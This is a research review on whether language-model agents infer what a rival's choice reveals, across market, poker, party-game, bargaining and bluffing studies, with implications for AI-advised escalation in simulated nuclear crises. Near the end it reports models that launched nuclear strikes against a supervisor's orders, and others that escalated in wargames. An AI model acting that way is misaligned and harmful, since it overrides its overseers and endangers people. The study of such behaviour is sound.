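Anyone testing models on the swap game would need to know how willing they are to trade in general. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, put eleven buyers and eleven sellers in a market where each knew only their own price limit. Six trades per round, at a price near $2, would have captured all the available gains from trade. In a classic 1962 experiment, people came close to this within five rounds.

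GPT-5.4 agents made only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round on average, often because they kept improving their own offers by a cent instead of accepting another agent's offer. They captured between 36% and 67% of the possible gains. Gemini 3.1 Pro captured 58% to 83%. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did best and reached 91% by the fifth round.

Each agent could judge a trade from its own limit, so this market does not test whether agents condition on acceptance either. But it points to a problem with giving models the swap game, because an agent that is merely slow to trade would look as if it understood why it should refuse.

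Models have looked better in other markets. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) repeated an experiment in which people typically bid an asset's price far above its value before it crashes. The asset pays 0.40 or 1.00 each period with equal probability, while cash earns 5% interest, and after thirty periods the experimenter buys the asset back for 14. The asset is worth 14 throughout, because 14 in cash would earn 0.70 in interest each period, the same as the asset's average payment.

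Twenty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or of GPT-4o kept prices close to 14. The average squared distance from 14 was 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8 for GPT-4o, compared with about 430 for the average price in markets of people. But GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 produced bubbles, and so did one of three markets that mixed six different models.

This is good evidence against the idea that models simply tend to gamble or follow a rising price. But every trader could calculate the value from the instructions and nobody had private information, so traders could learn nothing from each other's willingness to sell. GPT-4o priced this asset almost perfectly but lost money in Shah and colleagues' common-value auctions, where the value was uncertain and bidders had different information.

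### Trade caused by limited computing power

The experiments do not settle whether artificial agents have reasons to trade that the no-trade theorem overlooks. Li and Deng (2025) argue in *Will AI Trade?* that such reasons exist. They give their two agents the same beliefs and no private information, and limit only their computing power.

Li and Deng repeat a one-shot game endlessly. Each agent must commit in advance to a list of moves that eventually repeats, and its payoff is its average over all the rounds. An agent's "rationality level" is the length of the repeating part, on the assumption that longer patterns need more memory, and the agent cannot use a shorter one. They then ask what happens as both agents' lengths grow without limit while staying almost equal.

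Their example is matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match, and player 2 wins 1 if they don't. Suppose player 1 repeats heads-tails and player 2 repeats heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, each move in player 1's pattern meets each move in player 2's exactly once, so player 1 in effect faces an opponent who randomly shows tails two thirds of the time. Player 1 wins half the rounds but could win two thirds by always showing tails, a gain of one sixth. With longer patterns, the mix can get closer to half heads and half tails, and the possible gain shrinks towards zero.

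If both patterns have the same length, each move always meets the same opposing move. At least one player then wins no more than half the rounds, and that player could switch to a pattern that wins every round, raising their win rate by at least one half. The players therefore never settle, however long their patterns become.

Li and Deng prove that two almost equally powerful agents can reach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game exactly when their levels always differ after some point. If agents may also choose patterns shorter than their maximum, matching pennies has no equilibrium, because one player can always gain at least a third by changing strategy.

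They describe this as an inversion of the no-trade theorem, because agents now trade when they are alike and not when they differ. But they define "trade" as failing to reach an equilibrium, and nothing changes hands in matching pennies. The original theorem depends on what an agent's willingness to trade reveals about its private information. The agents in this model have none, so the model cannot show whether computing limits would make an agent miss what a counterpart's willingness reveals.

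The agents in the model also commit to their moves in advance and never respond to each other, whereas a language model in a market reads the history before each decision. The instability depends on ruling out real randomness, because if both players could toss a fair coin each round, they would be in equilibrium whatever their computing power. Li and Deng regard the fixed patterns as a reasonable abstraction of a model whose parameters no longer change after training, and leave markets with more than two agents for later work.

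## Whether language models infer hidden information from an opponent's move

A loss in a common-value auction shows that a bidder made a mistake, but not which one. To condition on acceptance, a player has to notice that the other side's move carries information, form the right belief about it, and act on that belief. People can fail at any of these steps. Some of Tingley and Wang's participants did not react to an opponent's move at all, while some of Ali and colleagues' participants knew what a vote would reveal but did not use it. With language models, researchers can look for the failing step by comparing what a model writes, what it does, and its internal activity just before it chooses.

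### What a bet gives away

Suppose Ann and Ben play a simple form of poker. Ben's hand is equally likely to be strong or weak. Ann's hand beats a weak one and loses to a strong one. There is $10 in the pot. Ben can bet $10, and Ann must then either pay $10 to see his hand or give up the pot. Ben bets with every strong hand and a third of his weak ones, so 60 hands look like this:

| Ben's hand | He bets | He does not bet | Total |
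|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Weak | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Ben has a strong hand in 30 of the 40 cases where he bets, so his bet raises the chance of a strong hand from 50% to 75%. If Ann pays to see his hand, she wins $20 a quarter of the time and loses $10 otherwise. She would lose $2.50 on average, so she should give up the pot.

She could wrongly pay for several reasons. If she doesn't connect Ben's bet with his hand, she expects to win half the time and gain $5 on average. If she does connect them but thinks he bets with two thirds of his weak hands, she estimates her chance of winning at 40% and expects to gain $2. Or she may correctly estimate her chance at 25% and pay anyway. Someone who sees only her decision cannot tell which mistake she made.

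### Reading an opponent's card from a model's internal activity

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to separate these mistakes with a larger poker game. Three language-model agents each hold one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20. They bet for up to three rounds, and the highest card still in the game wins. The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B because anyone can inspect these models' internal activity.

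The researchers recorded the numbers inside each model just before it chose its move. They then trained a probe, a simple formula, to predict the opponent's card from those numbers. Of 2,000 hands, they used 1,300 to train the probe, 300 to adjust its settings and 400 to test it. Separately, they showed each model the same betting record and asked which card the opponent was most likely to have.

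The probe identified the card more often than random guessing (5%) or always naming the most common card would. The models' own answers were much less accurate than the probe's. The probe's accuracy was stable when the researchers labelled the cards with letters, raised the bets or reordered the prompt. They conclude that the models form fairly accurate estimates but do not report them faithfully.

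That conclusion may overstate what the models infer. The probe was trained on the right answers for 1,300 hands, so it could learn how these opponents bet with each card. The models had no such training. Their internal activity might contain little more than the betting record, in which case the probe would be making the inference. Sobotka and colleagues checked for this in a different game by training a similar formula directly on the record of play. On the harder questions, that formula did no better than chance while the probe did well, which suggests that the model had made part of the inference. They did not run this check on the poker game.

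Another test comes closer to the calculation in Ann's game. For every card an opponent might hold, the researchers calculated how likely the opponent was to make the bet it made. These probabilities determine how much each bet should shift the odds, just as Ben's bet should make a strong hand three times as likely as a weak one. The researchers then measured how closely changes in the probe's estimates correlated with these correct shifts. The correlation was highest early on and had fallen below half its starting value by the third turn. Later moves also changed the estimates less than they should have.

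Someone who adjusts their beliefs too little can lose as much as someone who doesn't adjust them at all. If Ann lowered her estimated chance of winning from 50% to 37.5%, only halfway to the correct 25%, she would still expect to gain $1.25 by paying, so she would make the same mistake as someone who had ignored what the bet revealed.

The models also did worse when the inference took more steps. In a simpler repeated game with two possible moves, they had to tell which of two types of opponent they faced. When the types differed only in how often they chose each move, the probes for the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. When each type also behaved differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest version, the types differed in their payoffs, so a player had to work out how each type would behave before comparing that with what the opponent had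 done. Accuracy in this version, which most resembles working out why someone would accept a deal, was sometimes close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Acting on the estimate

If a model's choice depended on its estimate of the opponent's card, changing the estimate should change the choice. Sobotka and colleagues altered the model's internal activity in the direction that the probe associates with a higher card, then checked whether its play moved towards how it played when the opponent really had a higher card. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, this happened about half the time, which is no better than chance. In a similar test on the repeated games, the change had the expected effect in around 70% of trials.

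Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt had a stronger effect on the models' choices but did not consistently raise their payoffs. The models may have failed to act on good information, or the probe may have found a by-product of their processing that did not affect their choices.

The clearest evidence that models fail to act on what they infer comes from the repeated games, where the opponent chose between two moves with fixed probabilities. In about 95% of 1,000 games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Some of these gains were very small, such as when a model gave the better move a 90% chance instead of 100%, so the size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B's play covered only 34% of the distance between random choice and the best possible play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have closed nearly all of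 the remaining gap. Part of the problem was a preference for whichever move was labeled A.

The models would also have earned more by acting on their stated estimates. But in these repeated games, a player can learn the opponent's habits by counting past moves, and those habits reveal nothing about what a deal is worth. The result shows that a model can fail to use an estimate, but it doesn't show that this would happen when the model is deciding whether to accept a deal.

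### Guessing a secret and keeping one

Models can be very good at inferring hidden information when the clues are words. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* with a party game called The Chameleon. Four players see the same list of 16 words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which word is the secret. Each player in turn says one word related to the secret, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping detection or, if caught, by guessing the secret word.

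The other players therefore need clues specific enough to show that they know the secret, but vague enough not to give it away. They could win 23% of games by ignoring the secret, because they would catch the chameleon a quarter of the time by chance and the chameleon would have to guess among 16 words. The table shows results from 100 games per model, with the same model in every role.

| Model | Chameleon caught | Caught chameleon guessed the secret | Other players won |
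|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |

The models were good at inferring the secret word but bad at hiding it. GPT-4.1 guessed the word from the first clue alone about 85% of the time. Telling models to be cryptic helped only a little. When the researchers instead altered Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity to make its clues vaguer, caught chameleons guessed the secret 48% of the time, down from 86%. But the players also caught the chameleon less often, so the players' win rate rose only from 6% to 11%.

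To choose a good clue, a player must work out what someone else would infer from it. This is the same inference as conditioning on acceptance, but made by the player whose move reveals the information, and it concerns a move that nobody has made yet. The models' failure at choosing clues is therefore more relevant than their success at guessing. Language models know a lot about which words go together, so they can guess "industrial revolution" from "factory", "steam" and "coal" without considering why somebody chose those words. No people played the game under the same conditions, so we don't know whether they would have kept the secret better.

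### Knowing what the other side wants

Bargaining also tests whether models use what they know. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents based on Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms, including price, model, warranty and delivery date, and each side had its own private ranking of how much each term mattered. In some trials, one or both sides also received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. A good negotiator would use that summary to give way on terms that matter more to the other side and ask for something valuable in return.

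In the table, a score of 0 means a side's result was as good as walking away, and 1 means it got its ideal deal. Each row covers 100 trials.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. The seller's score fell, but by little enough that it could be due to chance. Informing only the buyer made almost no difference.

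The agents wrote out their reasoning before each offer, and another model extracted their statements about the other side. Informed buyers' statements about the seller's priorities were more than 70% accurate by the middle of the negotiation. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, so they were inferring something from the offers and messages. But when agents conceded something they thought the other side wanted, they typically gained little or nothing on their own priorities in the same offer. Sellers often gave up their preferred model or interior without getting a higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price.

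In another experiment, agents had to state what they would give and what they would ask for in return before making an offer. This did not make the deals more efficient, and when both sides were informed, the share of trials that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

These agents had accurate beliefs but used them badly. But as in the haggling over rice, nothing the seller knows changes what the deal is worth to the buyer, so the study is only indirect evidence about adverse selection.

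### Claims that might be bluffs

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) uses a game where the right inference can be calculated exactly. Two players each privately receive a number from 1 to 6 and claim to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns 1 each. Before seeing the other's claim, each player sets a threshold and automatically challenges any claim that reaches it. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. A player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 points, and the other player gains 2.

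In the equilibrium the researchers computed, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 equally often, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4 equally often, and players with other numbers claim them truthfully. A claim of 6 comes from an honest 6 with probability 1/6 and from a bluffing 1 with probability 1/12, so it is a bluff one time in three. Challenging it earns zero points on average, because it gains 4 points a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise. The same is true of claims of 3, 4 and 5. A player who saw no link between claims and numbers would think a claim of 6 was a bluff five times in six and would challenge honest opponents far too often.

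Five of the seven models gave usable data. When they had a number of 3 or lower, they bluffed between 11% and 73% of the time, compared with two thirds in equilibrium. Claude Haiku 4.5 was fairly close to that rate but bluffed with the wrong numbers. It bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, whereas equilibrium players always bluff with a 1 or 2 and never with a 3. So a bluffing rate close to equilibrium is poor evidence that a model worked out the equilibrium strategy. When the researchers replaced the story in the instructions with a bare description of the payoffs, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to 65%, while Claude Haiku's hardly changed.

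A technical fault ruled out the other two models, Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini. They often used up their limit of 1,024 tokens, or pieces of text, on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The software then recorded a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5, which looked like the play of a model that never bluffs. The first version of the paper treated these moves as real choices, and the researchers withdrew the conclusions based on them.

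Players set their thresholds before seeing a claim, so the thresholds could show whether models anticipate what a claim will reveal. Pechon-Elkins and Chun analyse how often models bluffed but not how well they chose their thresholds.

A similar problem arises with hidden offers in *Cattle Trade*, the card game used in Müller and Müller (2026). A player can offer money face down for another player's cards, and some money cards are worth nothing. The other player must accept without looking or make a counteroffer. Seven models accepted between 26% and 51% of such offers. A simple program that kept track of opponents' cards and money ranked above six of the seven, although the models received the same public information. But the program never accepted a hidden offer, so its success is better evidence that careful record-keeping helps than that reading an opponent's offer does.

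### Written reasoning and moves that have not happened yet

Written reasoning seems to help models form beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests that need no access to internal activity with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, and with GPT-5.4 mini, which did not. In almost all the tests, the two reasoning models reported much more accurate beliefs. They also did better on the version with red and blue rounds than on the simpler one, whereas GPT-5.4 mini did worse on it. The reasoning models' estimates still drifted from the correct updates over time, but more slowly.

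These are different models, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the writing. It is also weak evidence on whether writing leads to better choices, because the researchers compared payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini. Acting on its stated beliefs would have raised that model's payoff in only 8.5% of trials in games with two moves, but in 28.1% of trials in games with three. Cosentino and colleagues' negotiators reasoned in writing before every offer and still failed to profit from what they knew about the other side.

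People draw the right conclusion more often from a move they have seen than from one they must imagine, but none of these studies tests whether models do too by giving the same model the same decision before and after it learns the other side's move. In the poker, Chameleon and negotiation studies, the models mostly had to interpret moves that had already happened. The closest evidence is that GPT-4o did better in auctions where the price rose on a clock, but bidders in those auctions had nothing to learn from one another. A version of the swap game in which Ann sometimes sees Ben agree before she decides, run with and without written reasoning, would test the effects of both seeing the move and reasoning in writing.

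## What this implies for escalation decisions by language-model agents

A government in a crisis has to judge its rival's strength partly from what the rival is willing to do. A language-model agent advising the government or negotiating for it would have to do the same. The results from auctions and poker suggest that the agent could trust its own estimate too much or overlook what the rival's choice reveals. In a conflict, the second mistake can cause a war or prevent one, depending on the decision.

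### Why rational rivals should not both choose war

Fey and Ramsay's proof that mutual optimism cannot cause a war rests on addition. Two countries' chances of winning add up to 100%, and so do their shares of any settlement. If both choose to fight, each must expect war to be worth at least as much as settling, even after the costs of fighting. Their chances of winning, averaged over all the cases in which war breaks out, would then have to add up to more than 100%, which is impossible. So at least one side should take the other's readiness to fight as a sign that its own chances are worse than it thought, and settle.

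The proof also requires both sides to know that war is coming when they choose, so it assumes they make the inference that people often skip. Fey and Ramsay show that the result survives some biases, such as ignoring bad news, but even their biased leaders judge their chances using only the cases in which war occurs. A cursed leader uses all cases, so the proof does not cover her.

Leaders with different prior beliefs can also end up at war without making any mistake in reasoning. Fey and Ramsay prove that any game in which players process information badly has an equivalent in which they reason perfectly from different priors. If agents from two developers fought each other, we might not be able to tell from their choices alone whether they had reasoned badly or started from different priors.

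Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, object that the proof relies on two implausible assumptions, and that war can occur if either is relaxed and optimism is high enough. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answer that when either side can start a war, optimism on both sides is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. An agent's designer needs to know whether one side can start a war alone, because that determines whether a missed inference makes escalation more or less likely.

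### What a rival's choice reveals

As in the earlier example with two rules for starting a war, strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, peace is worth 0.5, and war is worth the chance of winning minus 0.1 for the losses from fighting. An agent should therefore fight only if its chance of winning is above 60%. Suppose that only rivals stronger than 0.6 are willing to fight.

| Rival's choice | Agent's strength | Chance of beating an average rival | Chance of beating rivals who make this choice | Neglect pushes towards |
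|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands firm | 0.7 | 70% | 25% | War |
| Accepts a ceasefire | 0.5 | 50% | 83% | Peace |
| Backs down after a threat | 0.5 | 50% | 83% | Restraint |

A rival that stands firm is probably strong. If war happens only if both sides stand firm, the agent in the first row can still settle, and it should. An agent that ignores what the rival's choice reveals values war at 0.6 instead of 0.15, so it fights.

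The same thing can happen after a rejected demand, a case that Fey and Ramsay discuss. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be weak or tough, and the agent would beat a weak rival 80% of the time and a tough one 20% of the time. Both types would accept a demand for 0.3 of the prize, but only a weak rival would accept a demand for 0.9. The higher demand is worth 0.5 on average, so it is sensible despite the risk. If the rival refuses, the agent knows that the rival is tough. War is then worth only 0.1, and the agent should lower its demand to 0.3 if it still can. An agent that ignores the refusal thinks it has an even chance of winning, values war at 0.4 and fights. The refusal would be weaker evidence if rivals expected a second offer, because weak rivals would then refuse the first offer too.

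**A rival that accepts a ceasefire** is probably weak. Either side can usually resume the fighting, so this is the compromise game, and an agent that ignores what the acceptance reveals is more likely to choose peace. The agent in the second row values fighting on at 0.4 if it ignores the acceptance and at 0.73 if it considers what the acceptance reveals. An adviser that reasoned correctly would therefore recommend continuing the war. This holds if the rival is hiding its strength and not just its cost of fighting. If the rival wants a pause to rearm, its acceptance suggests that it will be stronger later, and an agent that ignores this will agree to a ceasefire too readily.

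When a rival backs down, an agent can stop there or press on, as with a ceasefire. An agent that ignores what this reveals about the rival stops too soon. But a country that gives up a disputed island may still fight for its capital, so backing down once does not prove general weakness.

Before making the threat, the agent has to think about the rivals who would not back down, and here neglect makes it too aggressive. Suppose that a successful threat is worth 0.7 and that a threat the rival resists leads to war. Six rivals in ten back down. The other four are all stronger than an agent with a strength of 0.5, so the threat is worth

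0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.38,

which is less than leaving things alone. An agent that expects to face average rivals values the war at 0.4 instead of −0.1. It therefore values the threat at 0.58 and makes it. The same mistake can thus lead an agent to threaten too often and then to stop too soon when a threat works.

### An attack game without hidden strengths

Early simulations showed that escalation was worth studying. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found that in wargames all five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

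The most controlled recent experiment is in Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026). In each period, two copies of the same model simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The instructions rank the outcomes for each agent but don't give them numerical values. From best to worst, the outcomes are attacking while the other does nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. Games last at most ten periods, but the agents are told only that the number of periods is unknown.

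Chupilkin changed one feature at a time, adding a third agent, telling the agents there would be exactly ten periods, or letting them send public messages. Four models each played every version 20 times, for 320 games in all. The table shows how many games ended in an attack. The figures for individual models follow from the differences and averages Chupilkin reports.

| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Ten known periods | Messages |
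|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 42.5% |

The attacks are not evidence of poor reasoning, because in a single period attacking is better whatever the other agent does. If everyone knows there are ten periods, restraint is pointless in the last one, and therefore in the ninth, and so on back to the first. When the end is unknown, restraint can be the better choice if the other agent shows it too.

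Part of the increase with three agents also comes from having one more agent that might attack. If each agent had attacked independently as often as the basic game implies, the war rate would have risen to about 71%. Chupilkin observed 81%, so the agents seem to have become somewhat more aggressive.

In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before the agents could learn anything about each other. With messages, 33 of 34 did, although agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on. The fall in the war rate therefore cannot have come mainly from what the agents told each other. Knowing that they would be able to talk seems to have been enough to lower it.

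Chupilkin also recorded the agents' private explanations. GPT-5 often argued from caution, writing in one game that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Sonnet more often wrote that restraint was worth testing because the game might continue. When agents knew the game would last ten periods, they worked backwards from the last period in 27% of their explanations, compared with about 1% in the basic game. When they could send messages, they wrote more about trust, and one GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it a round in advance.

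In the basic game, half the explanations were about cooperating while the end of the game was unknown, and 28% were about caution or striking first. These shares overstate how common cooperative reasoning was, because peaceful games last longer and produce more explanations. Sonnet never attacked there, so it wrote 400 of the roughly 670 explanations. A written explanation also doesn't prove what caused a choice, and Chupilkin warns against treating the explanations as a direct view of an agent's thinking.

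No agent's strength is hidden in this game, so agents have nothing to infer about who would win a war. Chupilkin leaves private information about capabilities or resolve to future work.

### Simulated nuclear crises

The simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer, because the agents have to judge a rival from its conduct over many turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. In each turn, an agent assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The thirty possible actions ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war and were scored from −95 to 1,000 on a scale the agents did not see.

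The models' predictions of their rivals' actions come closest to measuring how much they learned from the rivals' choices. Claude's predictions missed the rival's actual action by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models did not share a single bias, since GPT-5.2 expected rivals to be less aggressive than they were, by 43 points on average, while Gemini expected them to be more aggressive, by 55. But predictions can be accurate simply because rivals repeat their actions, so a fair test would compare these errors with those of a rule that always predicts the rival's last action.

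The agents did revise their opinions of one another. GPT-5.2 acted much more forcefully in games with a deadline, and rivals rated its resolve as highly credible 67% of the time in those games, compared with 43% in games without one. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one.

In some games, agents read too much into a rival's past restraint. With one turn left before a deadline, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had failed to consider that a rival about to lose everything might behave differently. This mistake differs from cursedness because Claude did not ignore its rival's behaviour.

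Payne could follow up 268 nuclear-level actions, including threats and signals, and rivals stepped down after only 25% of them. No agent chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The scoring explains both results at least as well as a failure to learn from a rival's firmness does. Each turn, territory generally moved towards whichever side had escalated further, and a side that fell five points behind lost. Even an agent that fully understood how determined its rival was therefore had a reason to match the rival's escalation.

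Both sides in the simulation also knew roughly how strong the other was. As in Tingley and Wang's crisis game, an agent had to work out what its rival would do next, not who would win. The results come from only 21 games and three models that newer ones have since replaced, so they are better evidence of how agents can behave than of how often they will behave that way.

### Other causes of escalation

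Models choose nuclear options even when they have no rival's move to interpret. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying which country was making the decision, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, the share rose in scenarios that described a danger to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

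A model's five runs on the same crisis prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, although the order of the options also changed between runs. A single simulated war is therefore weak evidence of how a model tends to behave.

In other simulations, the escalation may come from the simulation itself. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, points out that a language model often also acts as the referee and decides what happens after an ambiguous action. If the referee describes a border patrol as an invasion, the players may respond sensibly to an attack that no player ordered. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states through a border dispute, and conclude that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

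We also can't rely on better reasoning to prevent escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and co-workers in which twelve models, including reasoning models such as o1, sometimes took catastrophic actions in simulations. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Disobeying orders and misjudging a rival are separate problems, and fixing one would not fix the other.

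### From auctions to wars

Unlike a bidder in a laboratory auction, a decision-maker in a crisis does not know the range of possible values, can talk to the other side and can lose far more than a little money.

Higher stakes did not remove the error in people, at least within the range that experimenters could afford. For an agent that earns nothing, the stakes are only words in its instructions. The nuclear scenarios suggest that such words can make some models more forceful, but a more forceful model does not necessarily draw better or worse inferences.

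A rival can claim to be strong, but a weak rival has good reason to make the same claim. Costly actions such as mobilising troops reveal more than claims do. Repeated contact gives the agent more evidence, but it also gives a weak rival a reason to stand firm now to look strong later. Firmness is then weaker evidence of strength, so the agent loses less by ignoring it.

The lack of a known prior matters most. To infer a rival's strength from its choice, an agent needs some idea of how strong rivals usually are and how strong and weak ones behave. An auction's rules can specify the range of values, but nobody announces the distribution of military strength. An agent with good reason to think itself much stronger may be right to fight a rival that stands firm, so an observer who does not know what the agent believed cannot call that choice a mistake.

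There are still reasons to expect the error to carry over. The inference has the same structure in both settings, and people miss it in the compromise game as they do in auctions. Models failed to follow longer chains of inference in Galanis's markets, and the negotiating agents knew what the other side wanted but gained little from it. A model that drafts a policy in advance, such as a rule for when to retaliate, must also reason about choices that no rival has made yet, and people do worst at that kind of reasoning.

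On the other hand, GPT-4o's auction losses came mostly from trusting its own estimate too much, so they are poor evidence that it ignores what others' choices reveal. Payne's agents constantly discussed what their rivals' moves meant. In a real crisis, an agent can often see the rival's move before it responds, and the models that reasoned in writing formed better beliefs from moves they had seen. Current models are also much stronger than those in the auctions.

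Overconfidence in one's own estimate therefore seems more likely to carry over than neglect of the rival's choice. It would also be dangerous, because two agents that each trusted a favourable estimate too much could both choose war. When a rival stands firm, both mistakes push an agent toward fighting. After a rival accepts a ceasefire, they can push in opposite directions, because an overconfident agent will fight on, while one that ignores the acceptance will tend to stop.

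### The missing experiment

The compromise game could separate these mistakes. Each side would learn its exact strength, a number from 1 to 100, so neither could be overconfident in an estimate of it. The winner of a war would get 90 points and the loser −10, while peace would give each side 50. In one version either side could start a war, and in the other war would happen only if both stood firm.

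The agent should first face a simple program instead of another model. If the instructions say that the program is willing to fight only when its strength is above 60, the agent does not have to guess how its rival behaves. In a control version, the program decides by tossing a coin, so its choice reveals nothing about its strength. The table shows the strength above which the agent should fight.

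| Rival | Who can force a war | Correct cutpoint | Cutpoint with complete neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights above 60 | Either side | 36 | 60 |
| Fights above 60 | Both must stand firm | 84 | 60 |
| Tosses a coin | Either rule | 60 | 60 |

An aggressive model would have lower cutpoints under both rules, and a peaceful one would have higher cutpoints, so the gap between the two cutpoints measures inference better than either cutpoint alone. The gap should be 48 points. It would be about 32 for a model with χ at 0.5 and zero for one that completely neglected the rival's choice. A gap close to zero would count as neglect if the model had also answered questions about the rules correctly.

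Half the agents should choose without knowing the rival's choice, and the other half after seeing it. If the gap appears only when the choice is visible, the model has trouble with contingent thinking. If the gap is missing in both cases, the model either doesn't connect the choice with the rival's strength or doesn't act on the connection. Asking separate copies how likely they are to win would help to tell these last two explanations apart without giving a hint to the copies that choose.

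The next step is to have models play copies of themselves and then other models. Each model's cutpoint should then be compared with the one that would have earned most against its rivals' actual play, as in Carrillo and Palfrey's analysis of their students. Self-play needs particular care because two copies together earn 100 points in peace and 80 in war, so a model that expects its copy to choose as it does may deliberately hold back at every strength. A model that only ignores what its counterpart's agreement reveals would still fight when its own strength was high.

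Each condition would need many runs because models often change their answers. It would also need both a neutral wording and a crisis story. A later version could leave out the distribution of strengths to test whether models from different developers start with different beliefs.

Several remedies that helped people could be tried on the agents:

- asking the model to choose for the case in which its decision matters, for example "the rival has held back, so war depends on you";
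- asking it what the rival's choice reveals before it decides, then scoring the decision, because people often gave the right answer and did not use it;
- letting it play repeatedly with full results, then changing the rule about who can force a war, to check whether it has learned the reason or only a number;
- having several copies discuss the decision, although groups of people corrected rare mistakes better than common ones.

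Successfully correcting the agents' reasoning should make war rarer where both sides must choose it, but more common where either side can start one. In the second case, a designer who wants fewer wars would do better to change the rule for starting one than to correct the reasoning.

One such change is Fey and Ramsay's "hot line", which lets either side settle after both have shown that they are ready to fight. In the experiment, agents that had both stood firm would get one more chance to withdraw. The difference between the share that withdrew then and the share that withdrew after a coin toss had chosen for the rival would show how much the agents had learned from the rival's readiness to fight.
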